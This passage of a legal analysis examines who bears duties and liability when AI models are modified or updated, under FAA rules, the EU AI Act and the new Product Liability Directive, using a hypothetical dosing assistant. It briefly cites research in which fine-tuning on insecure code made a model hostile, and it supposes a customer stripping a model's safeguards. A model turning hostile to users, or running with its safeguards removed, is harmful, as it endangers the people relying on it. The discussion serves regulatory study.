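The owners in 2007 and in the Error 53 cases all installed the update themselves, but the law supported only the second group. Their claims differed. An owner who alleges trespass must show that the maker acted without permission, while a customer relying on a consumer guarantee needs only a faulty product and no applicable exception. The alterations also differed, since unlocking removed a restriction Apple had imposed, while the repairs were meant to return the phone to its normal condition.

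The dosing assistant's wrapper is more like a phone repair than a car alteration, because it uses the model as the provider intended. A provider that rejected every complaint from customers with wrappers would be treating ordinary use of its product as misconduct. But businesses often have weaker statutory rights than consumers, so the integrator might have to rely on its contract.

### Aircraft owners must still apply the fix

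Aviation law addresses the opposite risk, that leaving an altered product unfixed may be more dangerous than updating it. When the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist in other aircraft of the same design, it issues an airworthiness directive. This legally binding order typically requires owners to inspect, repair or replace something by a deadline. Anyone who operates an aircraft that does not meet an applicable directive breaks the law.

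Under section 39.15 of the federal aviation regulations, a directive applies to every aircraft it identifies, even if someone has modified, altered or repaired the area the directive addresses. If the change affects the owner's ability to do the required work, section 39.17 requires the owner to ask the FAA to approve another method of compliance. The request should include specific steps for dealing with the danger, unless the owner can show that the change has already removed it.

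Suppose a directive requires owners to inspect a wing bracket for cracks, and one owner has already replaced the bracket with a stronger part. The owner cannot ignore the directive and has to make the case to the FAA for an exception or a change. The FAA might accept evidence that the new part does not crack, or it might approve a different inspection.

This burden of proof is the opposite of the one in the warranty rule because more is at stake. A wrong answer in a warranty dispute over who pays for a repair costs one side money. If an aircraft owner is wrong about a wing bracket, people may die, so the owner must satisfy the FAA before relying on the alteration.

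The original manufacturer also has duties. Under section 21.99 of the same regulations, if the FAA finds that design changes are necessary, the holder of the aircraft's design approval must submit them when asked. Once the FAA approves them, the holder must make the details available to all operators of aircraft built under that approval. The regulation does not exclude operators who have altered their aircraft.

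The closest AI equivalent is a model whose weights integrators have downloaded. Suppose the original provider discovers that the model sometimes drops a digit from a dose, and the provider publishes a corrected version. Under a rule like the FAA's, an integrator that had fine-tuned the old version could not keep using it just because the correction was incompatible with its changes. It would have to show that its fine-tuning had removed the fault, or propose another safeguard, such as calculating the dose with ordinary code.

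Such a rule would need a regulator able to judge the integrator's evidence, and a way to reach everyone using the model. Aircraft have registered owners, and the FAA requires approval for major alterations, so it can usually find out who has changed what. But anyone can download published weights, alter them and pass them on without telling the provider. A hosted model is easier to correct because the provider can replace it for every customer at once. Still, the ".5 mg" error shows why a provider should let integrators test even a well-intended fix first.

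## When does an integrator take on the original provider's duties under the EU AI Act?

Under the FDA's remanufacturing rules, a company that significantly changes a medical device must show that it is still safe. The EU AI Act applies a similar idea to AI but treats models and systems separately. A system is the finished product that people use. Hacker and Holweg explain that a model becomes part of a system when a company adds other components, such as a user interface. An integrator can therefore be responsible for a system without being responsible for the model inside it.

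The Act's heaviest duties for AI systems apply to those it classes as high-risk. Some are high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists their use, such as selecting job applicants. Others are products, or safety components of products, that an outside body must assess under other EU safety laws. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document it, allow for human oversight, make it accurate and robust, and carry out a conformity assessment to show that it meets these requirements. A deployer, which only uses the system, has fewer duties.

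The dosing assistant would probably be high-risk, because it would probably be a medical device that needs an outside assessment. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a provider as whoever develops a system and sells it under its own name. The integrator is therefore the assistant's provider from the start. The harder cases involve later changes, systems that another company built, and fine-tuned models.

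### When is a change substantial?

The AI Act's test comes from older EU product law. The Commission summarised that law in its 2022 *Blue Guide*, which does not bind the courts. As Schnurr sets out, the guide treats a modified product as a new one if it meets three criteria:

1. The change alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the initial risk assessment did not foresee.
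2. The nature of the hazard has changed, or the level of risk has increased.
3. A company makes the modified product available or, where the relevant law covers this, puts it into service.

The guide allows companies to treat software updates as maintenance if they do not affect compliance. Even after a substantial modification, a company does not have to repeat tests on aspects the change did not affect.

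Article 3(23) of the AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change to a system already on the market or in service that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

The AI Act's definition of "substantial modification" does not require an increase in risk or state how large the effect on compliance must be. Recital 128 is broader and covers any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture. Replacing the model inside an AI product seems at least as significant as replacing its operating system.

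The update affected the dosing assistant's compliance, because an assistant that displays ten times the right dose is not accurate. If the integrator had not planned for the new version, the change was probably a substantial modification. Only a test of the finished product would have revealed the dosing error, so in practice an integrator has to test after an update to find out whether the law requires a new assessment.

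### Changes declared in advance

Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if the system stays with its current user (European Commission, *Article 43*). For systems that continue to learn after sale, changes do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance as part of the initial assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. The FDA's change control plans for medical devices work similarly.

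The exception for systems that keep learning suits a system that retrains itself on user feedback. It fits poorly when the original provider replaces a hosted model, because the integrator's product has not learned anything. The integrator may not need the exception, though, because Article 3(23) already excludes changes the provider foresaw or planned from the definition of substantial modification, whether or not the system learns.

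An integrator could include future model upgrades in its first assessment, with tests like those in an FDA change plan. Merely stating that the model may change would probably not be enough. Schnurr argues that even planned changes must stay within the limits set in the risk assessment, because changes beyond them could create new risks.

Schnurr notes that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the first assessment, because this affects who has to reassess the system later. Small updates could also add up to a large change even if none is substantial alone. Schnurr suggests that the Commission consider a periodic check of their combined effect, but accepts that this would add to companies' work.

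### Three ways to become the provider of someone else's system

The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 25* covers companies that did not originally provide a system. A distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

- It puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service. A contract may allocate the duties differently.
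- It makes a substantial modification to such a system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk.

A change of purpose is enough for an integrator to take on the provider's duties, even if nobody alters the technology. Schnurr gives the example of a company that licenses a general-purpose AI system and builds a recruiting tool on it. The tool sends the system a job description and a batch of CVs, and the system returns a ranked shortlist. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system without training a model.

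Hacker and Holweg consider this boundary clear. In their example, an employer immediately becomes a provider when its personnel department runs a few candidates through ChatGPT for initial screening, even if staff check the results by hand. Schnurr is less certain about staff who rank candidates themselves but use an AI assistant to summarise CVs or compare qualifications, and warns that a low threshold could turn many ordinary users into providers. A high threshold is also a problem, because an applicant can miss out on an interview when a summary leaves out a qualification.

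AI agents, which plan and use other software on their own, make the boundary harder to apply. An agent could begin evaluating job applicants as part of a broader task without anyone deciding to use it for recruitment. Schnurr thinks the rule is poorly suited to such cases because it assumes somebody deliberately changed the system's purpose.

### What the original provider still owes

When a company becomes the new provider under Article 25, the original provider stops being the provider of that particular system but must cooperate closely with the new one. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, specifies that this cooperation includes, where relevant, supplying enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving the new provider targeted access for testing.

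The original provider can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. The Act does not specify where this notice must appear, and Schnurr asks whether the provider must also back it up with technical restrictions. A customer that ignores the notice still becomes a provider and takes on a provider's duties, but has no right to the original provider's help under this rule.

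Article 25(4) also requires the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies an AI system, model, tool, service or component for it to have a written agreement specifying the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The July amendment added "AI model" to the list. Companies that publish free and open-source tools are exempt, but those that publish general-purpose models are not, even though anyone can download an open-source one without contacting the publisher.

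This paragraph of the Act contains no opt-out. Before the amendment, Schnurr thought it was unclear whether a provider that had forbidden high-risk uses still owed help as a supplier. The amendment confirms that the paragraph covers models, but it does not resolve that question. It also allows authorities to fine companies for breaching the duty to cooperate or the duty to have a written agreement.

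The dosing assistant's integrator would mainly rely on the written agreement, since it built its own system on the provider's model. Advance notice of new versions and time to test them would help it comply, but Article 25(4) mentions neither. The AI Office, the Commission's AI department, may publish voluntary model terms for contracts with suppliers.

### A new model inside a hiring tool

In Schnurr's hiring example, the retailer bought software that its vendor had assessed for ranking applicants to entry-level shop jobs. Schnurr varies the facts to show which changes might be substantial.

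| Change | Who makes it | Is it a substantial modification? |
|---|---|---|
| The tool also evaluates employees for promotion, using performance and attendance data, and analyses applicants' videos | Retailer | Probably, if the first assessment did not anticipate it; the retailer would become the provider |
| The tool ranks applicants for every job the company advertises | Retailer | Unclear, because more people are affected but the data and functions are the same |
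| Staff retrain the tool on the past year's applications | Retailer | Unclear, because this is routine but may shift results between demographic groups |
| Staff adjust the scoring and lower the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's settings | Retailer | Unclear, because the risk may change although the code and training data do not |
| A newer general-purpose model replaces the old one and significantly changes the tool's accuracy | Vendor | It depends on whether the first assessment anticipated the change |

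The vendor is already the tool's provider, so replacing the model does not move any duties to the retailer. If the vendor's first assessment did not cover the new model, the next question is whether the change affects compliance. A large fall in accuracy clearly could. A model that is more accurate on average might too, if it ranked older applicants less reliably than the old one did. Schnurr proposes that the Commission's guidance cover significant changes in bias as well as in performance.

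If the change is substantial, the vendor must assess the tool again. For recruitment software, the vendor does this itself, without an outside body. So the vendor is the first to judge whether the new model requires an assessment and whether the tool passes, although regulators can investigate later.

Responsibility is less clear if the vendor does nothing and the model's provider redirects an existing model name to a new version. Read literally, Article 25 could make the model's provider responsible for the hiring tool, as a "third-party" that substantially modified a high-risk system already on the market. The model's provider could answer that it changed only its own model and may not have known the tool existed. Article 25(4) supports that answer because it gives a company that supplies a model the role of helping the system's provider, not replacing it. A regulator would probably turn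 to the vendor first.

### When nobody changed the system that failed

Schnurr also describes a hospital that connects four high-risk AI systems from different vendors through its clinical information system. System A estimates each patient's risk of death or major complications within 30 days of surgery. System B suggests how much anaesthetic to give during the operation and is more cautious with patients A rates as high-risk. System C monitors patients on the ward and warns staff if they deteriorate. It uses tighter alarm limits for A's high-risk patients and looser ones for low-risk patients to reduce false alarms. System D uses C's estimates to help allocate beds.

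A's vendor then releases a routine update that makes A's scores more accurate for elderly patients. The vendor had declared this kind of change in advance, so the update is probably not a substantial modification. But B and C may now receive scores outside the range their vendors tested.

Suppose A now gives a lower rating to an 80-year-old patient it would have rated as high-risk before the update. The new rating may be a better estimate, but C responds by loosening its alarm limits. C may therefore warn the nurses later than before, although nobody has changed it.

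A substantial modification requires a change to the system, and System C has not changed. System A has changed, but as planned. Each system's assessment could still be valid even though the four systems now work less safely together. Schnurr does not settle who should be responsible, and asks how regulators should apply the substantial modification test when a risk comes from several systems interacting.

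C's vendor must monitor how its product performs after sale, so it might notice that warnings were coming later, but by then patients would already have faced the extra risk. The rule on written agreements could also require A's vendor to share information with C's vendor, if A's score counts as a component of C. The hospital is well placed to spot the problem early because it connected the systems, but the Act does not clearly make it the provider of the whole arrangement.

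### Fine-tuning and the one-third test

The Act also places duties on providers of general-purpose models, such as keeping technical documentation. Providers of the most powerful models, which the Act classes as a systemic risk, must also assess and reduce the models' dangers and report serious incidents. An integrator that fine-tunes a general-purpose model might take on some of these duties, but the Act's articles do not address this directly. Recital 109 states only that, after a modification, the provider's obligations should be limited to that modification. Hacker and Holweg conclude that an integrator can become a provider by fine-tuning a model, but note that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

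Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, an integrator becomes the provider of a modified model if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. An indicator of such a change is that the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission says they will guide its enforcement.

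Integrators often do not know how much computing power the original provider used. The guidelines therefore set substitute figures of a third of 10^25 calculations for the most capable models and a third of 10^23 for others, according to law firm Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

Suppose a provider trained a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens, the fragments of words that language models process. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six calculations per weight for each token:

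6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 calculations

The threshold is a third of the computation used to train the original model, or about 2.1 × 10^24 calculations. If an integrator fine-tunes the model on 10 million tokens of its own records and goes through them three times, it uses about 1.3 × 10^19 calculations, or one part in 500,000 of the original training. It would have to train the model on about 5 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

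If the integrator did not know the original model's training compute, it would use a substitute threshold of about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. This is about one-sixtieth of the real threshold but more than 2,600 times the compute the integrator used. Slaughter and May reports that few modifications are likely to qualify for now, although the Commission expects more in future. An integrator that does qualify as a provider is responsible only for its modification, so it would document its own training data and changes, not the whole model.

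The test measures how much further training an integrator has done, not how that training changed the model. In Betley and colleagues' experiment, training on insecure code made GPT-4o hostile, yet that training would fall far below the threshold. Instructions, retrieval and tool wrappers involve no further training, so the test can't cover them.

The gap matters more for products that are not high-risk, because the integrator of a high-risk product has duties as the provider of the system however little it trained the model. Hacker and Holweg imagine an organisation that fine-tunes a powerful model on hate speech and offers it as a chatbot. The chatbot is not a high-risk system, and the original provider had no part in the fine-tuning. If the fine-tuning stays below the threshold, neither the organisation nor the original provider has to evaluate the modified model for systemic risks.

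### Adding a check on risk

Hacker and Holweg wrote about an earlier draft of the guidelines, which already contained the one-third test. They considered a stricter rule, under which every fine-tuned model would count as substantially modified unless thorough tests showed that its risks had not materially changed. They thought this rule would fit the Act's focus on risk but be too burdensome for many integrators.

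Instead, they would keep the one-third computing threshold and add "consequence scanning", a structured review of what could go wrong. The review draws on failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method that ranks possible failures by how severe, how likely and how hard to detect they are. An integrator would become a provider if it exceeded the threshold or if the review found a major new risk, unless it had extensive evidence to the contrary.

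Under this proposal, a company that connects a model to its ordinary business documents would normally not become a provider, but one that connects it to the files of a nuclear oversight agency probably would. Fine-tuning a model on carefully chosen industrial data would usually not make the company a provider, but fine-tuning it on data with known bias usually would. For example, skewed demographic data could make a model discriminate in housing or car insurance, neither of which the proposal classes as high-risk.

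Hacker and Holweg do not want every dangerous product to trigger the duties that apply to models. In their example of the maintenance assistant, tests designed for models would probably miss the error, because the testers would compare the answers with the same outdated manuals. They leave such cases to the high-risk rules, where those apply, and to compensation law. The dosing assistant raises a similar problem, because its error was in the wrapper, the software around the model.

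Their proposal would cover small changes with serious effects, which a computing threshold misses, but integrators would find it harder to predict whether they had become providers. A review also depends on someone thinking of the right danger. Developers reviewing insecure programming examples would expect the model to write insecure code, but few would expect it to become hostile on other subjects. To discover that, they would need to test the model's behaviour broadly, which is the burden Hacker and Holweg wanted to avoid.

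An upstream update can also make an earlier review out of date. For example, the insecure-code training did more harm to GPT-4.1 than to GPT-4o. An integrator that switched from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 and repeated the training would use far less computing power than the threshold both times, so it would have to rerun its tests on the new model to find the difference.

### Neither side has a clear duty to announce a change

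Schnurr finds that the Act contains little on how companies should tell each other about changes. A company that modifies someone else's system has no direct duty to inform the original provider, although providers of high-risk systems must register them in an EU database. A provider with many customers may find it difficult or impossible to monitor what they all build with its model.

The original provider has no clear duty to announce an update. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to keep documentation up to date for companies that build on them, but that is different from warning each customer before a change. The new duty to disclose known limitations and failure modes is closer to a duty to warn, but it applies only when another company has taken over as provider under Article 25 and the original provider has not opted out.

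Even that duty might not have helped the dosing assistant's integrator, because the provider might not have regarded ".5 mg" as a limitation or a failure. A written agreement could require the provider to notify the integrator of every new version, whether or not it expected trouble.

### When the rules apply

Article 25 does not yet apply to any high-risk system. The July 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk rules, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new dates. The table lists them alongside the dates for general-purpose models.

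| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties, including with fines |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules begin for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules begin for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

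The dosing assistant would fall under the last date, but its duties could shrink before then. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product laws already give equal protection, and it may limit some of the AI Act's requirements for those products, including the ones in Article 25.

A high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. The European Union's July regulation does not specify whether a new model counts as such a change. Suppose the integrator starts selling the assistant in 2027 and the provider replaces the model in September 2028. If the new model counts as a significant design change, the integrator has to meet all the high-risk requirements, including a conformity assessment, because of the provider's decision.

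The Commission must publish guidelines on both Article 25 and substantial modification, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 96*. The Commission's list of planned guidance, reposted as *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, includes both. In June 2026 Schnurr said they were still to come, and the July regulation set no deadline for either.

### The Cyber Resilience Act's approach to updates

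The Commission has already drafted guidance on software updates under the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for products with digital elements and defines substantial modification in almost the same way as the AI Act. Under the draft guidance, as Schnurr describes it, a company asks whether an update introduces new or greater risks that its original risk assessment did not anticipate. For instance, the update might give attackers a new way in, or make a known risk more likely or more harmful. The draft includes examples of both routine and substantial updates.

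Schnurr recommends the Cyber Resilience Act's method as a model for the AI Act, but not its specific thresholds, because the Cyber Resilience Act covers only cybersecurity. For the dosing assistant, the equivalent question would be whether the new model made a wrong dose more likely. The provider, looking only at its model, could reasonably answer no, so the integrator would have to answer the question for the whole product.

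## Who must compensate an injured person under the new EU product liability rules?

The AI Act determines which company must check a high-risk system, but it does not entitle an injured patient to compensation. The main route to compensation for a defective product in the EU is the Product Liability Directive. The European Union's new version, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), replaces a 1985 directive and covers products that companies place on the market from 9 December 2026. Liability is strict, so the injured person does not have to show that anyone was careless.

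Directives take effect through national laws, so a patient in Germany or Austria would sue under that country's act. The German government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026), includes an explanatory memorandum that interprets the directive's harder passages. The memorandum does not bind the EU's Court of Justice, which makes the final decision on what the directive means.

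### Software is a product, but information is not

Article 4(1) of the directive includes software in its definition of a product, a question US courts have not settled. Recital 13, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain the law's purpose, adds that this applies "irrespective of the mode of its supply or usage", as quoted in Lexaris' *Monitoring Gesetzessammlung*. A program that runs in the cloud is therefore a product, as is one on the user's own computer. The recital also treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer.

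Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody develops or supplies it as part of a business. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for its faults, though the volunteers who wrote it are not. A large company that publishes a model's weights may not qualify for the exemption, because supplying something for free can still be a commercial activity.

Recital 13 also excludes information, such as the contents of an e-book. Wagner (2026), in *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, an expert opinion for the German parliament, argues that this exclusion covers wrong advice from a chatbot, even if it harms someone's health. Wagner relies on a case about an Austrian newspaper that printed advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. The Court of Justice held that the 1985 directive did not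 cover the reader's injury.

The dosing assistant's integrator could try this argument, since a dose on a screen is information. But the model's answer was correct and the injury came from software that misread it, which looks like a malfunction rather than bad advice. The argument would be stronger if the model had invented a wrong dose. The original provider could also use it, because its model delivered only text.

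### When a product is within the manufacturer's control

Under the 1985 directive, a court looked mainly at the product as it was when it went on sale. The new directive takes account of makers that can still change a product afterwards. If the manufacturer keeps control after the sale, Article 7 tells courts to consider the moment when that control ended. Article 4(5) defines the manufacturer's control in two parts:

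- The manufacturer adds, connects or supplies a component, including a software update, or modifies the product. The same applies if it authorises or consents to someone else doing so.
- The manufacturer has the ability to supply software updates or upgrades, either itself or through another company.

Under the second part, a manufacturer can have control without doing anything. According to the German memorandum, a court should judge the product as of the moment of injury if the manufacturer still has control then. This answers when to judge a hosted model that never leaves its developer's computers, which three of the American bills leave open. The provider of the dosing model would answer for the version that wrote ".5 mg" rather than the version it first offered.

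The memorandum infers that a manufacturer that can still update its product should adapt it to new safety requirements or risk liability. The directive creates no separate duty to issue updates, and a product is not defective merely because the manufacturer has released a better version. Even so, Kulaga, writing for the German chambers of commerce, objects that the rules make manufacturers responsible for a product's entire life.

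### Who counts as a manufacturer

A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, has someone else make it, or sells it under their own name. The dosing assistant's integrator is therefore its manufacturer from the start. A company that develops a product for its own use also counts, which would cover a hospital that builds an AI tool for its wards.

Article 8(2) also makes liable anyone who substantially modifies a product "outside the manufacturer's control" and then supplies it or puts it into service. Whether a change is substantial depends first on the product safety law that applies, such as the AI Act. If that law has no test, the directive uses much the same one as the Commission's *Blue Guide*, under which a change is substantial if it was unforeseen and makes the product more dangerous. A software update can meet this test, as can changes an AI system makes by continuing to learn.

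The maker of a defective component is also liable if the component makes the finished product defective. Components include software and "related services", meaning digital services without which a product could not perform one of its functions. In the German memorandum's example, a self-driving car crashes because its navigation service suddenly fails, and the carmaker and the navigation company are both liable if the carmaker agreed to the connection. A hosted model fits the definition of a related service well, since the dosing assistant cannot work without it.

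If someone connects a component to a product without the product manufacturer's consent, only the component's maker is liable for its defects. For components and products made outside the EU, the importer and the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU are liable alongside the manufacturer. This could help patients when the model comes from an American company.

### The defences, and the one that updates remove

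Article 11(1) lists the defences, and the company has to prove any that it relies on. Four of them matter most for modified AI systems:

| Defence | Who can use it |
|---|---|
| The defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market | Any manufacturer |
| Nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific knowledge available when the product went on sale or while the manufacturer controlled it | Any manufacturer |
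| The defect results from the design of the finished product, or from instructions its manufacturer gave | The maker of a component |
| The defect relates to a part that the modification did not affect | Someone who modified the product |

Without Article 11(2), a company whose product worked until an update could defend itself by arguing that the defect arose after the sale. The article removes this defence where the defect comes from software, an update, a related service, a missing safety update or a substantial modification, "provided that it is within the manufacturer's control".

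Companies are unlikely to succeed with the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect. Wagner knows of no case in 40 years in which a manufacturer used it successfully under the German product liability act. The defence would be especially weak for the decimal error, because safety bodies had warned about ".5 mg" for years and a simple test would have revealed the problem.

### Is a hosted model ever outside its provider's control?

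A company that substantially modifies a product becomes its manufacturer only if it does so outside the original manufacturer's control. The ability to update a product is enough for control, and the provider of a hosted model can always update it. Read literally, the rules mean that no customer could ever modify a hosted model outside the provider's control, so no customer could become its manufacturer by modifying it.

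#### The literal reading

Read literally, the modifier rule would never apply to a hosted model. The provider would remain its only manufacturer, even if a customer deliberately trained it to be dangerous. Many ordinary products would also fall outside the rule. If a workshop refurbished a phone with an unsafe battery, it would not become the manufacturer of the altered phone, because the phone maker could still send updates.

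This reading has some merit. The directive defines control only once, and a defined term normally means the same thing throughout a law. A provider that can update its model can also correct it and may be better able to pay than a small integrator.

#### The reading based on consent

The alternative, which the German bill adopts, is to ask whether the manufacturer made or agreed to the particular change. Section 5 applies to anyone who substantially modifies a product without the manufacturer's agreement ("ohne Einverständnis des Herstellers"). The memorandum bases this condition on the first part of the definition, which covers modifications that the manufacturer performs or consents to. The ability to supply updates appears only in section 8, which sets the date for judging the product.

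*Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Wendehorst, 2026), another opinion for the German parliament, also links the modifier rule to the first part of the definition of control. Wendehorst, a Vienna law professor who worked on early drafts of the reform, considers that definition one of the directive's weak points.

The directive's wording also supports the consent reading. If the ability to send updates always meant control, the first part of the definition would add almost nothing for software, because nobody would need to ask whether the manufacturer had consented to a modification. On balance the consent reading is more convincing, but only the Court of Justice can settle the matter.

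It is unclear how the definition's two parts fit together, because the English text has no "and" or "or" between them. The German bill adds "or", which makes the ability to update sufficient by itself.

#### A dispute over one line of the German bill

If a customer secretly removes a model's safeguards and somebody is hurt, the provider would argue that the defect arose later. The Bundesrat, which represents the German states, said the bill seemed to deny this defence whenever the manufacturer had kept control of the product, whereas the directive denies it only if the particular cause, here the removal of the safeguards, was also within the manufacturer's control. It proposed adding this requirement to the bill.

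The government refused because it considered the requirement already covered by a cross-reference. Its memorandum describes the rule as applying to a manufacturer that makes the modification or has control over it, so the government seems to agree with the Bundesrat about the result. A court that read only the bill's text could still reach the opposite result.

#### What counts as consent

If consent is the test, courts must decide how specific it has to be. According to the German memorandum's summary of recital 18, a manufacturer does not consent to a connection merely by making it technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to forbid it. The memorandum uses the same idea of consent for modifications, and the table applies it to common ways of adapting a model.

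| What the integrator does | Has the provider consented? | Likely consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tunes the model through the provider's paid service | Yes, since the provider carries out the training | The provider cannot plead that the defect arose later |
| Builds a wrapper around a hosted model | The wrapper does not change the model, so the question hardly arises | The integrator is the manufacturer of the finished product |
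| Fine-tunes downloaded weights under a licence that allows changes | Unclear, because a general permission may not cover a particular change | The integrator may become the manufacturer of the altered model |
| Removes safeguards in breach of the provider's terms | No | If the change is substantial, the integrator becomes the manufacturer of the altered model |

The definition of "control" will matter less to most injured people than it seems, because an integrator that sells its own product is liable as that product's manufacturer under any definition. It matters more when someone alters a finished product without making a new one. Suppose the home-care agency changed the dosing assistant's settings, without the integrator's agreement, so that it also calculated doses for newborns. The agency would become the manufacturer under the consent reading but not under the literal one, since the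 integrator can still update the assistant.

### Who pays for the overdose

Suppose the integrator first sells the dosing assistant in 2027 and the patient is injured after the provider's update.

The integrator is liable as the manufacturer of the assistant, which was clearly defective. It cannot use the defence that the assistant was safe when it went on sale, because a software update caused the defect. The integrator could argue that the update was outside its control because the provider changed the model without asking, but this argument is weak. In Recital 50's example, a smart television is sold as including another company's video app, and the app still counts as within the television maker's control. The integrator likewise sold the assistant and the model as one product, and it could have updated the wrapper.

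The provider is liable only if the model itself was defective and made the assistant defective. The patient could argue that the provider should have expected customers to use software to read its model's replies. Article 7 requires courts to consider the foreseeable effect of other products that people use with the product. The provider would answer that ".5 mg" is a correct way to write the dose.

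Even if the court found the model defective, the provider could argue that the assistant failed because of the wrapper's design. The directive leaves it unclear whether this defence works when the design is only part of the cause. Article 13(1) suggests it does not, because a company's liability to the injured person is not reduced when someone else's act also contributed. A court could reconcile the two rules by allowing the defence only if the design fully explains the defect. The provider could not then use the defence for an interaction failure, since the wrapper worked until the update.

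The home-care agency only used the assistant, so the directive does not make it liable. The patient might still have a claim against it under national law, for instance if it failed to train its carers.

#### If the assistant was already on sale

Many AI products went on sale before 9 December 2026, and the old rules still apply to them. According to the German memorandum, a later update does not bring older software under the new law unless it is a substantial modification. If the integrator had launched the assistant in 2025, the patient's rights could depend on whether the new model was a substantial modification, which is also uncertain under the AI Act. The patient might argue that the provider's new model version was a new product, so the new rules applied to the provider even if the old ones applied to the integrator.

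### What the patient has to prove

An injured person usually cannot see how the software works. Under Article 9, a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible. According to the German memorandum, the company may also have to compile new documents from information it already holds. The integrator might have to produce the wrapper's code and a record of the model's replies, and the provider might have to produce its test results and the date of the switch.

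The disclosure order covers only evidence that the defendant has. A patient who sues the integrator alone may therefore learn little about the model, which is a reason to sue both companies. Courts must also protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who can see a document.

Article 10 then lets courts presume some of what the claimant would otherwise have to prove:

- The court presumes a defect if the company fails to disclose evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if the injury came from an obvious malfunction in normal use.
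- The court presumes that the defect caused the injury if the injury is of a kind that typically results from such a defect.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or causal link is likely.

The company can try to disprove each presumption. The memorandum's example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes, and showing 5 mg for a 0.5 mg prescription seems almost as clear. One would also expect a tenfold overdose to cause injury. The patient should therefore have little trouble proving the case against the integrator.

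The case against the provider is harder, because a malfunction of the assistant does not prove that the model was defective. The patient would probably rely on the rule for technically complex products. According to the memorandum, claimants must explain why proof is so difficult but need not prove the difficulty itself. The memorandum lists the workings of an AI system as one example of such difficulty.

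Wagner points out that Articles 7 and 10 contradict each other on safety rules. Article 7 treats a product that fails to meet the required level of safety as defective, but Article 10 only lets a court presume a defect when a product breaks a safety rule, and a company can rebut that presumption. If the assistant broke the rules for medical devices, it is therefore unclear whether the integrator could argue that it was safe anyway. Wagner expects the Court of Justice to have to decide.

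The patient has three years to start proceedings from when they learned, or should have learned, of the injury, the defect and the company responsible. The claim generally expires ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. A substantial modification restarts the ten years, but an ordinary update does not.

### Who bears the cost in the end

If both companies are liable, Article 12 makes them jointly and severally liable, so the patient can claim the full loss from either. Neither can limit its liability to the patient by contract. If a provider's terms of use forbid medical uses, they do not bind a patient who never agreed to them.

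Compensation can fall if the injured person was partly at fault. A carer's failure to notice the suspicious dose would not normally affect the patient's claim, because the patient is not responsible for the agency's staff.

The company that pays can then seek reimbursement from the other under national law. Section 15 of the German bill divides the loss according to the circumstances, particularly which side mainly caused the harm. According to the memorandum, the cost is expected to end up with the manufacturer best able to prevent the defect. In an interaction failure, both companies could have prevented the defect, the integrator by testing different number formats and the provider by giving notice of the change.

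A contract can remove the right of recourse. Article 12(2) allows a small software company to agree with its customer that the customer will not seek repayment. The German government thinks any two companies can waive recourse as long as the injured person's rights are unaffected, although the article could be read as excluding larger companies. In the government's view, the article only confirms what was already possible. If that is right, a large provider could require integrators to give up recourse as a condition of using its model. The integrator would then bear the whole loss even if the provider's update had mainly caused it.

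### Losses the directive does not cover

The directive protects only individuals, and only against death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and data loss. The injured person can also recover financial losses that follow from one of these harms, such as lost wages, but not purely financial losses. The table applies these rules to some typical failures of modified AI systems.

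| Loss | Covered? |
|---|---|
| A patient receives an overdose | Yes |
| Recruitment software wrongly rejects a job applicant | No, if the loss is only financial |
| An insurance chatbot charges someone too much because of their sex | No |
| An AI agent deletes a family's photographs | Yes |
| An AI agent deletes a company's accounts | No |
| The home-care agency pays to replace the faulty assistant | No |
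| Faulty software causes a crash that damages a delivery van used only for work | No |

Wagner calls the exclusion of work property absurd. If a crash damaged a work van and a private car, the car's owner could claim under the directive but the van's owner could not. The exclusion dates from 1985, when lawmakers thought of product liability mainly as consumer protection.

People whose losses the directive does not cover must rely on contracts or national fault-based liability law. German courts have long allowed claims for damage to business property under their general law of negligence. Wendehorst notes that courts can make such claims easier by reversing the burden of proof, and that the AI Act's new safety duties could lead to forms of liability that companies cannot fully predict.

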